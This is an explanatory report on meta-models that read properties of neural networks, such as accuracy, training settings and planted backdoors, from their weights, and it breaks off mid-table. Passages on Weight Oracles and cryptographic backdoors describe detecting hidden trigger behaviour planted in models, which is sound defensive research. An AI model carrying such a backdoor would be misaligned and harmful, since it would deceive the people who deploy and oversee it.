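# Meta-models: neural networks that read the properties of other networks from their weights

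## What it means to give one network another network's weights

A meta-model is a neural network that takes another trained network's weights as input and predicts a property of that network, such as its accuracy or what data it was trained on. Researchers who build meta-models call their field weight space learning. They use trained networks as data, the way image recognition uses photographs, and public model hubs hold millions of trained networks. Some of the earliest meta-models, from 2020, read image classifiers with about five thousand weights each. By November 2026, researchers were giving raw weights to general-purpose language models.

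A neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its job well, and "the weights" usually means both. Listed in a fixed order, they form one long list of numbers, θ. The architecture is the plan of how many neurons there are and how they connect. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that θ and the architecture together fully specify what the network does on every possible input, which is the founding observation of the field.

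In this report, a meta-model takes the weights of another network, the target network, as input. Some authors use "meta-model" more loosely. *Meta-Models* (2024), for example, applies the word to a language model that interprets another model's internal signals while that model runs.

### The task

Suppose someone has trained a few thousand networks and recorded the weights θ and some property y of each. Researchers call this collection a model zoo. The task is to learn from it a function g such that g(θ) predicts y for networks not used in the learning. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) gave an early formal statement of this task for accuracy. It defined y as the share of test images that a network classified correctly, and chose g to make the average of (g(θ) − y)² small over the zoo. The function had to be accurate only for weights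 that training can produce, not for every possible list of numbers. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits g into two steps, one that compresses θ into a short vector and one that predicts y from that vector, and calls the two together a meta-model.

Anyone can measure a network's accuracy by running it on some labelled images, and Unterthiner and colleagues concede that this would be a very strong competitor to predicting accuracy from weights. They mainly wanted to learn how training shapes weights, and saw some saving in computation as a minor benefit. The practical case for meta-models therefore rests mostly on properties that are harder to test than accuracy.

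Test networks that played no part in the learning can still be near-copies of networks that did, if the two share all their training settings and differ only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). Putting one copy in the training half of a zoo and the other in the test half makes the task too easy. Unterthiner and colleagues found this risk in an earlier collection of networks, where the quantity to predict varied by about 10⁻⁵ between seeds and 10⁻³ across the collection, so they used one seed per setting. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises a well-known zoo of ResNet18 image classifiers because its networks differ *only* in their seed, which leaves a meta-model little except noise to predict. The same paper notes that most evaluations still use small networks, and it adds new zoos with target networks of up to 86 million weights.

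Obtaining the recorded facts for training a meta-model can be difficult. Researchers can measure y directly when it is accuracy, but when it is a hidden behaviour, they usually have to plant the behaviour during training and record that they did so. Atkinson points out that if people already knew how to establish the property for the networks they care about, they would not need a meta-model. The hope is that a meta-model trained on planted cases will also work on natural ones.

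Researchers have tried to read properties ranging from single numbers to sentences. Accuracy is the simplest. Eilertsen and colleagues, also in 2020, predicted training settings from the weights, such as the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, try to determine which categories of image a model's training data contained. Atkinson describes work by Langosco and colleagues that looked for backdoors in image models. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the same work, a meta-model was given the weights of a transformer that a compiler had produced from source code, and it wrote out the code. *LoRAcles* trains language models to answer questions in plain English about what fine-tuning taught another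 model.

### How to score the answers

Three scores recur in this literature. R² is the usual one when y is a number. It compares the predictions with the laziest reasonable alternative, which is to guess the average every time:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of the best constant guess)

If three networks have accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%, guessing 50% for all of them gives squared errors of 100, 0 and 100, which add up to 200. A meta-model that predicts 45%, 50% and 60% has a total squared error of 25, so its R² is 1 − 25/200 = 0.875. A perfect meta-model scores 1, and one that does no better than the constant guess scores 0 or less.

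Sometimes only the order matters, for instance when choosing the best of several networks. Kendall's tau measures how well the predictions order the networks. It is the number of pairs they put in the right order minus the number they put in the wrong order, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a meta-model predicts 70, 80 and 90 for the same three networks. Every prediction is 30 points too high and R² is −12.5, but the order is perfect, so tau is 1. If it predicts 80, 70 and 90, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Random ordering gives values around 0. Unterthiner and colleagues used tau when they applied a meta-model to networks trained on a different set of images, because the predictions shifted up or down as a group but the ranking stayed reasonably accurate.

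The standard score for yes-or-no properties such as backdoors is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored network scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a backdoored network with a clean one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

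A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for one kind of backdoor, compared with 0.445 for a crude detector based on the total size of the weights. At the threshold the paper describes, its detector catches 94% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. If ten networks in a thousand had backdoors, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 clean ones.

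### Many weight lists, one function

The main difficulty with weights as an input is that very different lists can describe exactly the same network. A small example is enough to see it. The function

f(x) = 3·relu(2x) − relu(x)

is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output (hidden neurons are those between input and output). One hidden neuron has input weight 2 and output weight 3. The other has input weight 1 and output weight −1. With the input weights first, the list is (2, 1, 3, −1). Now swap the two neurons, taking their connections along. Separately, go back to the original list, double the first neuron's input weight and halve its output weight.

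| Change | Weight list | Function written out | Value for x > 0 | Value for x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3, −1) | 3·relu(2x) − relu(x) | 6x − x = 5x | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | (1, 2, −1, 3) | −relu(x) + 3·relu(2x) | −x + 6x = 5x | 0 |
| First neuron rescaled | (4, 1, 1.5, −1) | 1.5·relu(4x) − relu(x) | 6x − x = 5x | 0 |

All three lists give the same output for every x, but they are not close as points in space. The distance between the original list and the swapped one is √34, about 5.8. The distance from the original list to (0, 0, 0, 0), a network that always outputs zero, is only √15, about 3.9. A meta-model that compared networks by the distance between their weight lists would therefore rate the zero network as more similar to the original than the swapped network is, even though the swapped network's outputs are identical to the original's.

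The swap is an example of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. The rescaling is an example of scaling symmetry. Because relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by α and dividing its output weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. A network's symmetries depend on its components. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists several, including a sign flip for networks that use tanh instead of relu and a much larger family of matrix transformations in the attention layers of transformers.

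A layer of 64 neurons has 64! orderings, about 10⁸⁹. Each layer can be reordered independently, so two such layers have about 10¹⁷⁸ combined orderings. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) gives the general count as (N!)ᴷ for K hidden layers of N neurons each. Each neuron can also be scaled by any positive number, so the set of equivalent lists is infinite.

Swapping and rescaling may not account for all the redundancy. The example (2, 1, 3, −1) computes 5·relu(x), and so does (1, 1, 2, 3), but swapping and rescaling can't turn one into the other. Rescaling never changes the product of a neuron's input and output weights, and those products are 6 and −1 in the first network but 2 and 3 in the second. The example is a special case because both neurons switch on at the same point, x = 0. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, without such coincidences, two-layer relu networks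 have no symmetries beyond permutation and scaling. Less is known about deeper networks. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways extra symmetries can arise, and shows that for some designs a sizeable share of all weight settings has no extra symmetries.

A meta-model can respect a symmetry in two ways. It is invariant if its output stays the same when the symmetry acts on its input. For example, a predictor of accuracy should return the same number for all three lists in the table. It is equivariant if its output changes in the same way as its input. Suppose a meta-model returns an importance score for each hidden neuron, and gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the original list. It should then give 0.1 and 0.9 for the swapped list. If ρ is the reordering, invariance means g(ρθ) = g(θ) and equivariance means g(ρθ) = ρg(θ).

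Whether a meta-model should ignore a symmetry depends on the property it is meant to predict. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) distinguishes properties of the function, such as accuracy, from properties of a particular set of weights, such as their overall size. In the table, the squares of the weights add up to 15 for the first two lists and to 20.25 for the third. A meta-model that predicts accuracy should ignore that difference, but one that recovers training settings may need it, because some settings directly affect the size of the weights.

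### Four responses

The simplest method is to feed the flat list of weights to an ordinary network. This can work well when the target network is very small. Unterthiner and colleagues reached an R² of 0.970 from flat lists of 4,970 weights, so *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* is too sweeping when it says that the method performs poorly. For larger networks or subtler properties, researchers have mostly used one of four other approaches.

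One approach is to keep an ordinary meta-model and change its input. Summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights, do not depend on the order of the neurons. In the example, the input weights average 1.5 before and after the swap (rescaling does change the average, to 2.5). But these statistics don't record how the neurons are connected. The alternative is to keep the full list of weights and train the meta-model on many randomly reordered copies of each network, so that it learns to disregard order. Atkinson tried this on 60,000 image classifiers, each trained to pick out one of 1,000 kinds of object. The meta-model was trained to predict which kind. The correct kind was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time without reordering and 86.2% with it, and results kept improving up to 400 reordered copies per network. These copies cover a tiny sample of the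 possible orderings, so the meta-model evidently generalised from them, but training also involved several hundred times as many examples.

Equivariant layers build the symmetry into the meta-model. Such a layer applies the same rule to every neuron of the target and lets neurons exchange information only through operations that ignore order, such as sums. Reordering the target's neurons then reorders the intermediate results in the same way, and a final sum over neurons gives an invariant answer without the meta-model having to learn anything about order. Dayan and colleagues prove that, despite this constraint, the prominent permutation-equivariant designs for plain layered networks can approximate any continuous property of the target's function as closely as one likes. The theorem shows that suitable weights for the meta-model exist, but not how many target networks one would need to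 find them.

A canonical form removes the ambiguity before the weights reach the meta-model. In the example, one could rescale each neuron until its input weight is 1, then sort the neurons by output weight, largest first. All three lists in the table then become (1, 1, 6, −1). *W2T* (2026) does something similar for LoRA adapters, which store a fine-tuning update as the product of two thin matrices and have an ambiguity of their own. Sorting can be unstable, because a tiny change in a weight can swap two neurons that are nearly tied. Matching the neurons of two large networks properly is a hard combinatorial problem, and Han and colleagues list the computation it requires among the main obstacles to using canonical forms.

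The last approach, probing, needs almost no list of symmetries. A probe is an input, usually a learned one, that the researcher passes through the target network or one of its layers, and the response serves as a description of the network. All three networks above output 5 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. Because equivalent networks respond identically, responses to probes passed through the whole network are invariant to every symmetry, including ones nobody has catalogued. But they describe the network only through its response to those inputs, which gives up part of the advantage of using weights.

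### Weights, activations and behaviour

The two more familiar ways to study a network both involve running it on inputs. In behavioural testing, researchers examine the outputs. In activation-based methods, they examine the activations, which are the numbers that neurons inside the network produce along the way. Activations are rich evidence, and the methods for reading them are much more developed than those for reading weights. However, both approaches give information only about the inputs somebody thought to try.

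Reading weights matters a lot for detecting backdoors, because only a tiny fraction of possible inputs may trigger one. The small transformers in Kabra and colleagues' experiments take four symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000, which allows 10¹² inputs, and real language models accept vastly more. Kabra and colleagues also cite work by Draguns and others on cryptographic backdoors, whose triggers no efficient method can find. The weights are the same for every input, so a meta-model that reads them does not have to guess the trigger. Atkinson makes the same argument about "unknown unknowns", behaviours so rare or specific that no test set includes them, though he adds that it would be foolish to discard activations and sees weight reading as a complement to them.

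The argument has a major gap because the weights may determine the answer to a question without making it easy to compute. In a mild example from Unterthiner and colleagues, meta-models did better with summary statistics of each layer than with the full list of weights, even though anyone with the full list can calculate the statistics. R² rose from 0.970 to 0.984 on one of their zoos. They suggest this is probably because some of the statistics require sorting thousands of numbers, which the meta-models could not learn to do, and because a shorter input is easier to learn from.

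Kabra and colleagues ran into a more severe version of this problem when they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to take in the weights of a transformer with about 2,000 and predict its output. When the language model had to work through one block of the transformer in a single pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that used only the numbers going into the block, and ignored the block's weights, scored 45.1%, so the language model was making no use of the weights. The researchers then had the language model do only the multiplications by weight matrices, in five separate passes, and used ordinary code for the steps in between. Accuracy on unseen transformers rose to 99.0%. Kabra and colleagues expect that finding the cryptographic backdoors would also require a meta-model that carries out parts of the target's computation.

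A meta-model that can't work out what a network computes can still score well by relying on simpler clues. Atkinson tested for this by scrambling the neurons of his image classifiers without moving their connections to match, which destroys what a network does but preserves the statistics of its layers. With one layer scrambled, the meta-model still identified the original object far more often than chance, and it got worse as he scrambled more layers. It had apparently learned to use both the wiring and the layer statistics. A network's architecture can also provide clues. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, observes that 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs are enough to make a network look like one trained on CIFAR-10, a famous set of small photographs.

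## Predicting the accuracy of small image classifiers

Accuracy is easy to measure, even for a very large model zoo. Unterthiner and colleagues took advantage of this in 2020 to build the Small CNN Zoo, which researchers still use to compare meta-models. It holds about 120,000 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture.

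### The Small CNN Zoo

The zoo consists of four collections of about 30,000 networks each, one for each of four sets of labelled images with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The researchers converted CIFAR-10 and SVHN to greyscale so that one architecture would fit all four sets. The architecture has three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, a step that averages each filter's response over the whole image, and a final layer that turns the 16 averages into ten class scores. Networks this small are poor classifiers, and the best reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN.

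Within a collection, the networks differ in how they were trained. For each one the researchers drew a new combination of settings at random:

- the optimiser (plain gradient descent, Adam or RMSProp)
- the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, over a hundredfold range
- the method for choosing the random starting weights, and their spread
- the activation function (relu or tanh)
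- the share of neurons switched off at random during training
- the strength of a penalty on large weights
- the fraction of the training images used, from 10% to all of them

Every run lasted 86 passes through the data, regardless of how well it was going, and many ended with poor accuracy. In three of the collections, the most common accuracy is around 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. In the SVHN collection, it is around 19%, the share of images in the largest class.

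### Inputs, predictors and scores

The largest input was the flat list of 4,970 weights. The main alternative was a list of 56 statistics (4 × 2 × 7): the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles, computed separately for the weights and the biases of each of the four layers.

The researchers compared three predictors. One was a linear model with its output squeezed between 0 and 1, and another was an ordinary fully connected network. The third used boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Boosted trees are not a neural network, so they are not strictly a meta-model, but they mostly matched or beat the network. They learned from 15,000 networks in a collection and gave these R² values on the rest:

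| Input to the boosted trees | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| The 170 weights of the final layer | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| 56 per-layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Seven statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings, without any weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

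Predictions from the 56 statistics were the most accurate in all four collections. On CIFAR-10, the reported errors imply that a typical prediction was off by about 1.5 percentage points. The linear model reached an R² of only 0.727 with the same statistics, so their relation to accuracy is far from linear.

### Moving to other images and other designs

Predictors trained on one collection of networks did not accurately predict the absolute accuracy of networks trained on other images. Most of the MNIST networks are more than 60% accurate and none of the CIFAR-10 networks are, so a predictor trained on one collection is calibrated to the wrong range of accuracies for the other.

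The ranking transferred much better. Kendall's tau was 0.85 to 0.93 when the boosted trees were tested on the collection they had learned from, and 0.60 to 0.80 on another collection. Without ties, a tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.80 means 90%. Transfer was worst from SVHN to MNIST and best from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

Predicting accuracy was harder when the network design changed. Unterthiner and colleagues tested this on 216 ResNets, a deeper kind of CNN. Other researchers had trained these networks on the colour version of CIFAR-10, reaching up to 93% test accuracy. Because ResNets have too many layers for the 56 statistics, the predictor used only the 14 that describe the final layer. Tau was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths of ResNet. These rankings were better than chance, but in two of the three groups about a third of the pairs were in the wrong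 order, so the predictor would not be much use for choosing a model.

The predictions matched the ResNets' accuracy on their training images slightly better than their accuracy on new ones. In the Small CNN Zoo the two accuracies are nearly equal, because networks this small hardly overfit (memorise their training images at the expense of accuracy on new ones). A predictor trained on the zoo therefore cannot learn the difference between the two, even though that difference is the most important factor in choosing between large networks.

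The researchers also trained 10,000 fully connected networks on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Here a predictor's ranking got steadily worse the more the networks differed in size from those it was trained on. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 networks of width 8 had a tau of 0.92 at that width, 0.76 at width 16, 0.65 at width 32 and 0.56 at width 64.

### Why a few statistics do so well

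In the last row of the table, a predictor that saw only the training settings, and no weights, still reached an R² of 0.92 to 0.94. No single setting was enough (the learning rate alone gave at most 0.035), but together the settings largely determine a network's accuracy. They also affect the size of its weights. This suggests that predictors that read weights succeed largely by inferring roughly how a network was trained and predicting the accuracy that usually results.

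In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 CNNs on five sets of images, discarded the failed runs, and built meta-models to predict each network's settings from its weights. For networks with a fixed design of 92,868 weights, a deep meta-model that read the weights as a flat list identified the image set, the optimiser, the activation function and the method for choosing starting weights fairly accurately. Of the six settings they tried, only the batch size (the number of images per training step) was hard to recover.

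A linear classifier using 480 per-layer statistics predicted the image set, optimiser and activation function almost as accurately as the deep meta-model. Most of the information about the optimiser was in the biases of the convolutional layers. The best predictor of the image set was how sharply neighbouring weights differed in the first layer's filters, which respond to edges in the pictures.

Eilertsen and colleagues also gave meta-models slices of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, taken from anywhere in networks of many designs. The method for choosing the starting weights was among the easiest settings to recognise from a slice, and it had the most influence on accuracy. A predictor can therefore infer a good deal about a network's likely accuracy from this setting alone.

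On CIFAR-10, the settings leave 6.6% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, while the 56 statistics leave only 1.6%, so the weights contain information about how a particular run went as well as about its settings. Some of this information is very simple. All biases in the zoo start at zero, and presumably they move little in a network that fails to learn. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, Unterthiner and colleagues found one group that performed near chance. The largest final-layer bias was below 0.1 in every network in that group and above 0.1 in all the others. Many runs in the zoo failed, so separating failures from successes probably accounts for a good part of the high R².

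Another of their experiments suggests that the predictor depended much more on the size of the weights than on how most of the network was wired. They took the boosted trees that had all 4,970 weights as input and shuffled the individual weights within each convolutional layer before making a prediction. Unlike a permutation symmetry, this would ruin most working networks. Yet the predicted accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average when they shuffled weights and biases separately. Shuffling the final layer in the same way changed it by 5.9 points, and dividing every weight by ten changed it by 11.4.

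Networks with similar weight statistics can differ widely in accuracy. In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) summarised each network by 32 histograms of its weights, taken from the first layer to the last. In one cluster of similar summaries, they found two networks trained on MNIST with test accuracies of 99.0% and 19.6%.

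Training every network with the same settings could remove the shortcut, but it may also leave little difference in accuracy to predict. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* trained 4,000 networks per image set this way, and they all reached similar accuracies. To spread the accuracies out, it mislabelled varying numbers of training images. The number of wrong labels then becomes a new hidden cause of accuracy, and it may leave its own marks in the weights.

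*When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) examined a more direct check, which is to rewire a network and see whether the meta-model detects the change. The rewiring changed accuracy by at least half a percentage point in 49 of 60 CIFAR-10 networks. But neither of the two prediction targets that the researchers tried fully suited the check. The first target was accuracy. Simple statistics of the weights could predict it, so there was a shortcut to rule out, but a meta-model could match the rewired networks' accuracy without following the particular rewiring. The second target was the class that a network assigns to each image. This did depend on the particular rewiring, but none of the statistical shortcuts that the researchers tried could predict it, so the check had no shortcut to rule out.

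### Ranking models by their spectra

In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney applied a fixed formula to the weights of large published networks and compared the results with the networks' reported accuracies. This method needs no model zoo or trained predictor.

Martin and Mahoney's formula uses the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW for each weight matrix W, which measure how strongly W stretches its inputs in different directions. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are often much larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to this tail, in which the density of eigenvalues falls off as λ^(−α), so a smaller α means more very large eigenvalues. They then weighted α by the size of the largest eigenvalue and found that, in nearly every family of networks, a smaller weighted α correlated with higher test accuracy.

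*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) extended the comparison to hundreds of public models. Measures of the overall size of the weights tracked accuracy among well-trained models, but often failed to distinguish them from poorly trained ones. Martin and colleagues argued that the power-law measures could distinguish the two. Their rule of thumb is that most layers of a good model have an α between 2 and 6. Others have since used such measures to decide how much of each layer to prune and when to stop training.

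*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) argues against the whole approach. Part of the argument rests on scaling symmetry. Multiplying one layer of a relu network by a positive number b and dividing the next by b leaves the network's function unchanged, but multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by b². Any measure that depends on the size of the eigenvalues can therefore take almost any value for the same function. This objection does not apply to plain α, because multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number does not change the shape of their distribution.

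To test α, they replaced the weights of single layers in trained networks. They began with 100 fully connected networks that averaged 96.8% accuracy on MNIST and had an average α between 2 and 6 in every layer. Resetting the fourth layer to its untrained starting weights lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, but resetting layers this way often raised their α far above 6. Filling the same layer with new random weights reduced accuracy to about chance, and the values of α were much the same as before. They also randomised layers in two large image classifiers and two versions of the language model GPT-2. The rank correlation between a layer's α and the resulting performance was between −0.13 and 0.01, where 0 means no relation.

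These experiments refute the idea that a good α guarantees a good network, or the reverse. They are weaker evidence against using α to compare normally trained models, since normal training does not produce networks with one random layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with α held fixed at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. They suggest that published models tend to fall in the "good" range partly because of the usual choice of starting weights. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) is among the papers that still defend the opposite view.

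*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) may explain why both sides have supporting results. Its spectral measures predicted accuracy almost perfectly when the networks differed in how many of their training labels were wrong, but failed when the networks differed in their training settings. So variation in settings, which helps a trained predictor, can make a fixed formula fail. The predictor learns which accuracies go with the patterns that settings leave in the weights, while the formula can't adjust for those patterns.

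### Results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Small CNN Zoo as a standard test and now usually score predictions by Kendall's tau. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) collects results from earlier papers and adds a new method, HiddenProbe. This method passes 128 learned images through each target network and records the responses of every layer, so it doesn't work from the weights alone. The comparison includes the CNN Wild Park, a zoo whose networks also differ in depth, width and other parts of their design.

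| Method | CIFAR-10 (grey) | SVHN (grey) | CNN Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of weights, ordinary network | 0.880 | 0.809 | not reported |
| Per-layer statistics | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.719 |
| Best method using only weights | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.874 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.940 |

CIFAR-10 left little room for improvement. Predictions from the statistics ranked about 4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 2% for HiddenProbe. Unterthiner and colleagues had reported a tau of 0.93 in 2020, so if the test sets are comparable, better designs for reading weights have raised tau by about 0.01 in six years. The gains are larger on SVHN, and largest on the Wild Park, where the networks' designs vary. The best weights-only score on the Wild Park comes from *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026), which turns each network into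 a graph.

The statistics are also a respectable baseline for small transformers. Sarangi and colleagues list a tau of 0.881 for transformers trained on MNIST and 0.841 for ones that classify news articles, compared with 0.920 and 0.916 for HiddenProbe. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that accurate prediction for the ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier, will need more advanced methods than simple statistics. Researchers also use the seven statistics as a baseline for predicting other properties, such as which of 100 classes of image a model's training data contained (*The Reference Matters*, 2026).

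A newer version of the task is to predict a network's final accuracy from its weights partway through training. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) does this so that weak networks in a group can be dropped early. Unterthiner and colleagues had suggested a similar use, stopping training runs that are going to fail. Testing on labelled images is a weaker alternative here than it is for finished networks, because it measures only the network's current accuracy.

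## Layers that respect the reordering of neurons

In early 2023, two research groups published equivariant layers. These layers respect the reordering of neurons by design, unlike an ordinary network that reads the weights as a flat list, and they use the connections between neurons, which summary statistics leave out. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) presented Deep Weight-Space Networks (DWSNets), and *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented neural functional networks (NFNs). For plain layered networks, the two groups' basic layers are mathematically equivalent.

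### How reordering acts on the weights

Layer m of a plain network has a weight matrix Wₘ and a list of biases bₘ. Row j of Wₘ holds the weights coming into neuron j of that layer, and column k holds the weights coming from neuron k of the layer before. The layer turns the previous layer's outputs hₘ₋₁ into

hₘ = σ(Wₘhₘ₋₁ + bₘ),

where the activation function σ acts on each number separately.

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix by P on the left reorders its rows, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ on the right reorders its columns. If Pₘ describes the new order of the neurons in layer m, the weights and biases change as follows:

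Wₘ becomes PₘWₘPₘ₋₁ᵀ, and bₘ becomes Pₘbₘ.

The rows of Wₘ move because layer m's own neurons moved, and the columns move because the previous layer's neurons did. The network's function stays the same. If layer m receives its inputs in the new order, as Pₘ₋₁hₘ₋₁, then its output is σ(PₘWₘhₘ₋₁ + Pₘbₘ) = Pₘhₘ, the old output in a new order, because Pₘ₋₁ᵀPₘ₋₁ is the identity. The network's inputs and final outputs are not reordered because they have fixed meanings, and swapping the score for "cat" with the score for "dog", for example, would change the function.

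### Deriving the layer

The goal is a linear map that takes the target's weight matrices and returns matrices of the same shapes, with the property that reordering the target's neurons reorders the result in the same way. If we consider only one matrix W between two hidden layers, each entry Yⱼₖ of the result is a weighted sum of all the entries of W. In general, each pair of an output position and an input position has its own coefficient.

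Equivariance removes most of this freedom. A reordering can carry any row to any other row, and any two different rows to any other two different rows, and the same goes for columns. The coefficient that connects an input entry to an output entry therefore can't depend on where the two entries are. It can depend only on whether they share a row and whether they share a column, which leaves four possible values. Regrouping the sum gives

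Yⱼₖ = a·Wⱼₖ + b·(mean of row j) + c·(mean of column k) + d·(mean of all entries).

For a 32 × 32 matrix, an unrestricted linear map has about a million coefficients (1,024²). This one has four.

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), and let a = 1, b = 2, c = −1 and d = 1. The row means are 1.5 and 4.5, the column means are 2 and 4, and the overall mean is 3.

| Position | Entry | 2 × row mean | −1 × column mean | Overall mean | Output |
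|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 2 | 3 | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 3 | 9 | −2 | 3 | 13 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 6 | 9 | −4 | 3 | 14 |

The output has rows (5, 4) and (13, 14). If we swap the two rows of W, the same calculation gives (13, 14) and (5, 4), so the output rows swap too.

The map can use neighbouring layers in a similar way. Neuron j's incoming weights are in row j of Wₘ and its outgoing weights are in column j of Wₘ₊₁, so the map may add a multiple of that column's mean to row j of the output. Suppose the outgoing weights of the two neurons average 0 and 4, and the coefficient is 0.5. The map then adds 0 to the first row and 2 to the second, which gives (5, 4) and (15, 16). When the neurons change places, their outgoing weights move with them, and so do these additions. Likewise, the map may add a multiple of the mean of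 row k of Wₘ₋₁ to column k of the output. It can also use the biases of neurons j and k and the overall means of all the other layers. Both groups proved that their lists of terms cover every linear map with the required symmetry.

The first and last matrices need separate treatment, because inputs and outputs are not interchangeable. Navon and colleagues give each input and output its own coefficients, which requires many coefficients when the network has many inputs or outputs. Zhou and colleagues offer this version and one with fewer coefficients, which treats inputs and outputs as if they could be reordered but attaches a marker to each so that the meta-model can distinguish them. They also extended the layer to simple convolutional networks, where filters can be reordered but the positions within a filter can't, so the layer handles each filter as a single entry made up of several numbers.

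### From layers to a prediction

A working meta-model stacks several of these layers. The first layer turns each weight from one number into several, called channels, and the coefficients a to d become small matrices that mix the channels. Between layers, the meta-model applies relu to every number separately, which preserves the symmetry. After the last layer, it averages each matrix over its rows and columns. This makes the result invariant, because reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the average. For example, the four outputs in the table average 9 in either row order. An ordinary network then turns the averages into a prediction.

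The relu steps are essential because without them the whole stack would be linear, and its final averages would depend on a hidden matrix only through the mean of its entries. The relus let the result depend on combinations that per-layer statistics can't capture, such as a neuron with large incoming weights and small outgoing ones.

On the Small CNN Zoo, Zhou and colleagues compared NFNs with predictors that used per-layer statistics. The NFNs reached a Kendall's tau of 0.934 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.931 for the SVHN networks, while the statistics-based predictors reached 0.915 and 0.843. A smaller version of the NFN reached 0.922 and 0.856.

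### Classifying an image from the network that stores it

Accuracy prediction is a weak test of whether a meta-model uses the connections between a network's neurons, because simple statistics already predict accuracy well. Both groups therefore also used implicit neural representations (INRs), small networks that each store one image or shape in their weights. An INR for a greyscale image is trained on that image's pixels to take the two coordinates of a point and return the brightness there. An INR for a 3D shape takes three coordinates and returns the distance to the shape's surface. The meta-model has to classify the image or shape from the weights alone.

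INRs suit this purpose because researchers can make one for every image in a labelled collection. All the INRs can also share the same training settings, so the settings give away little about the answer. (Navon and colleagues did stop training early once an INR reproduced its picture well enough, so simple pictures may have had shorter runs.)

Navon and colleagues made one INR for each of the 70,000 images in MNIST and in Fashion MNIST. They split each set of INRs into 55,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each INR had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, for a total of 1,185 weights and biases, and started from its own random weights. All the meta-models had about 550,000 parameters. Guessing the class of an image at random would be right 10% of the time.

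| Meta-model | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
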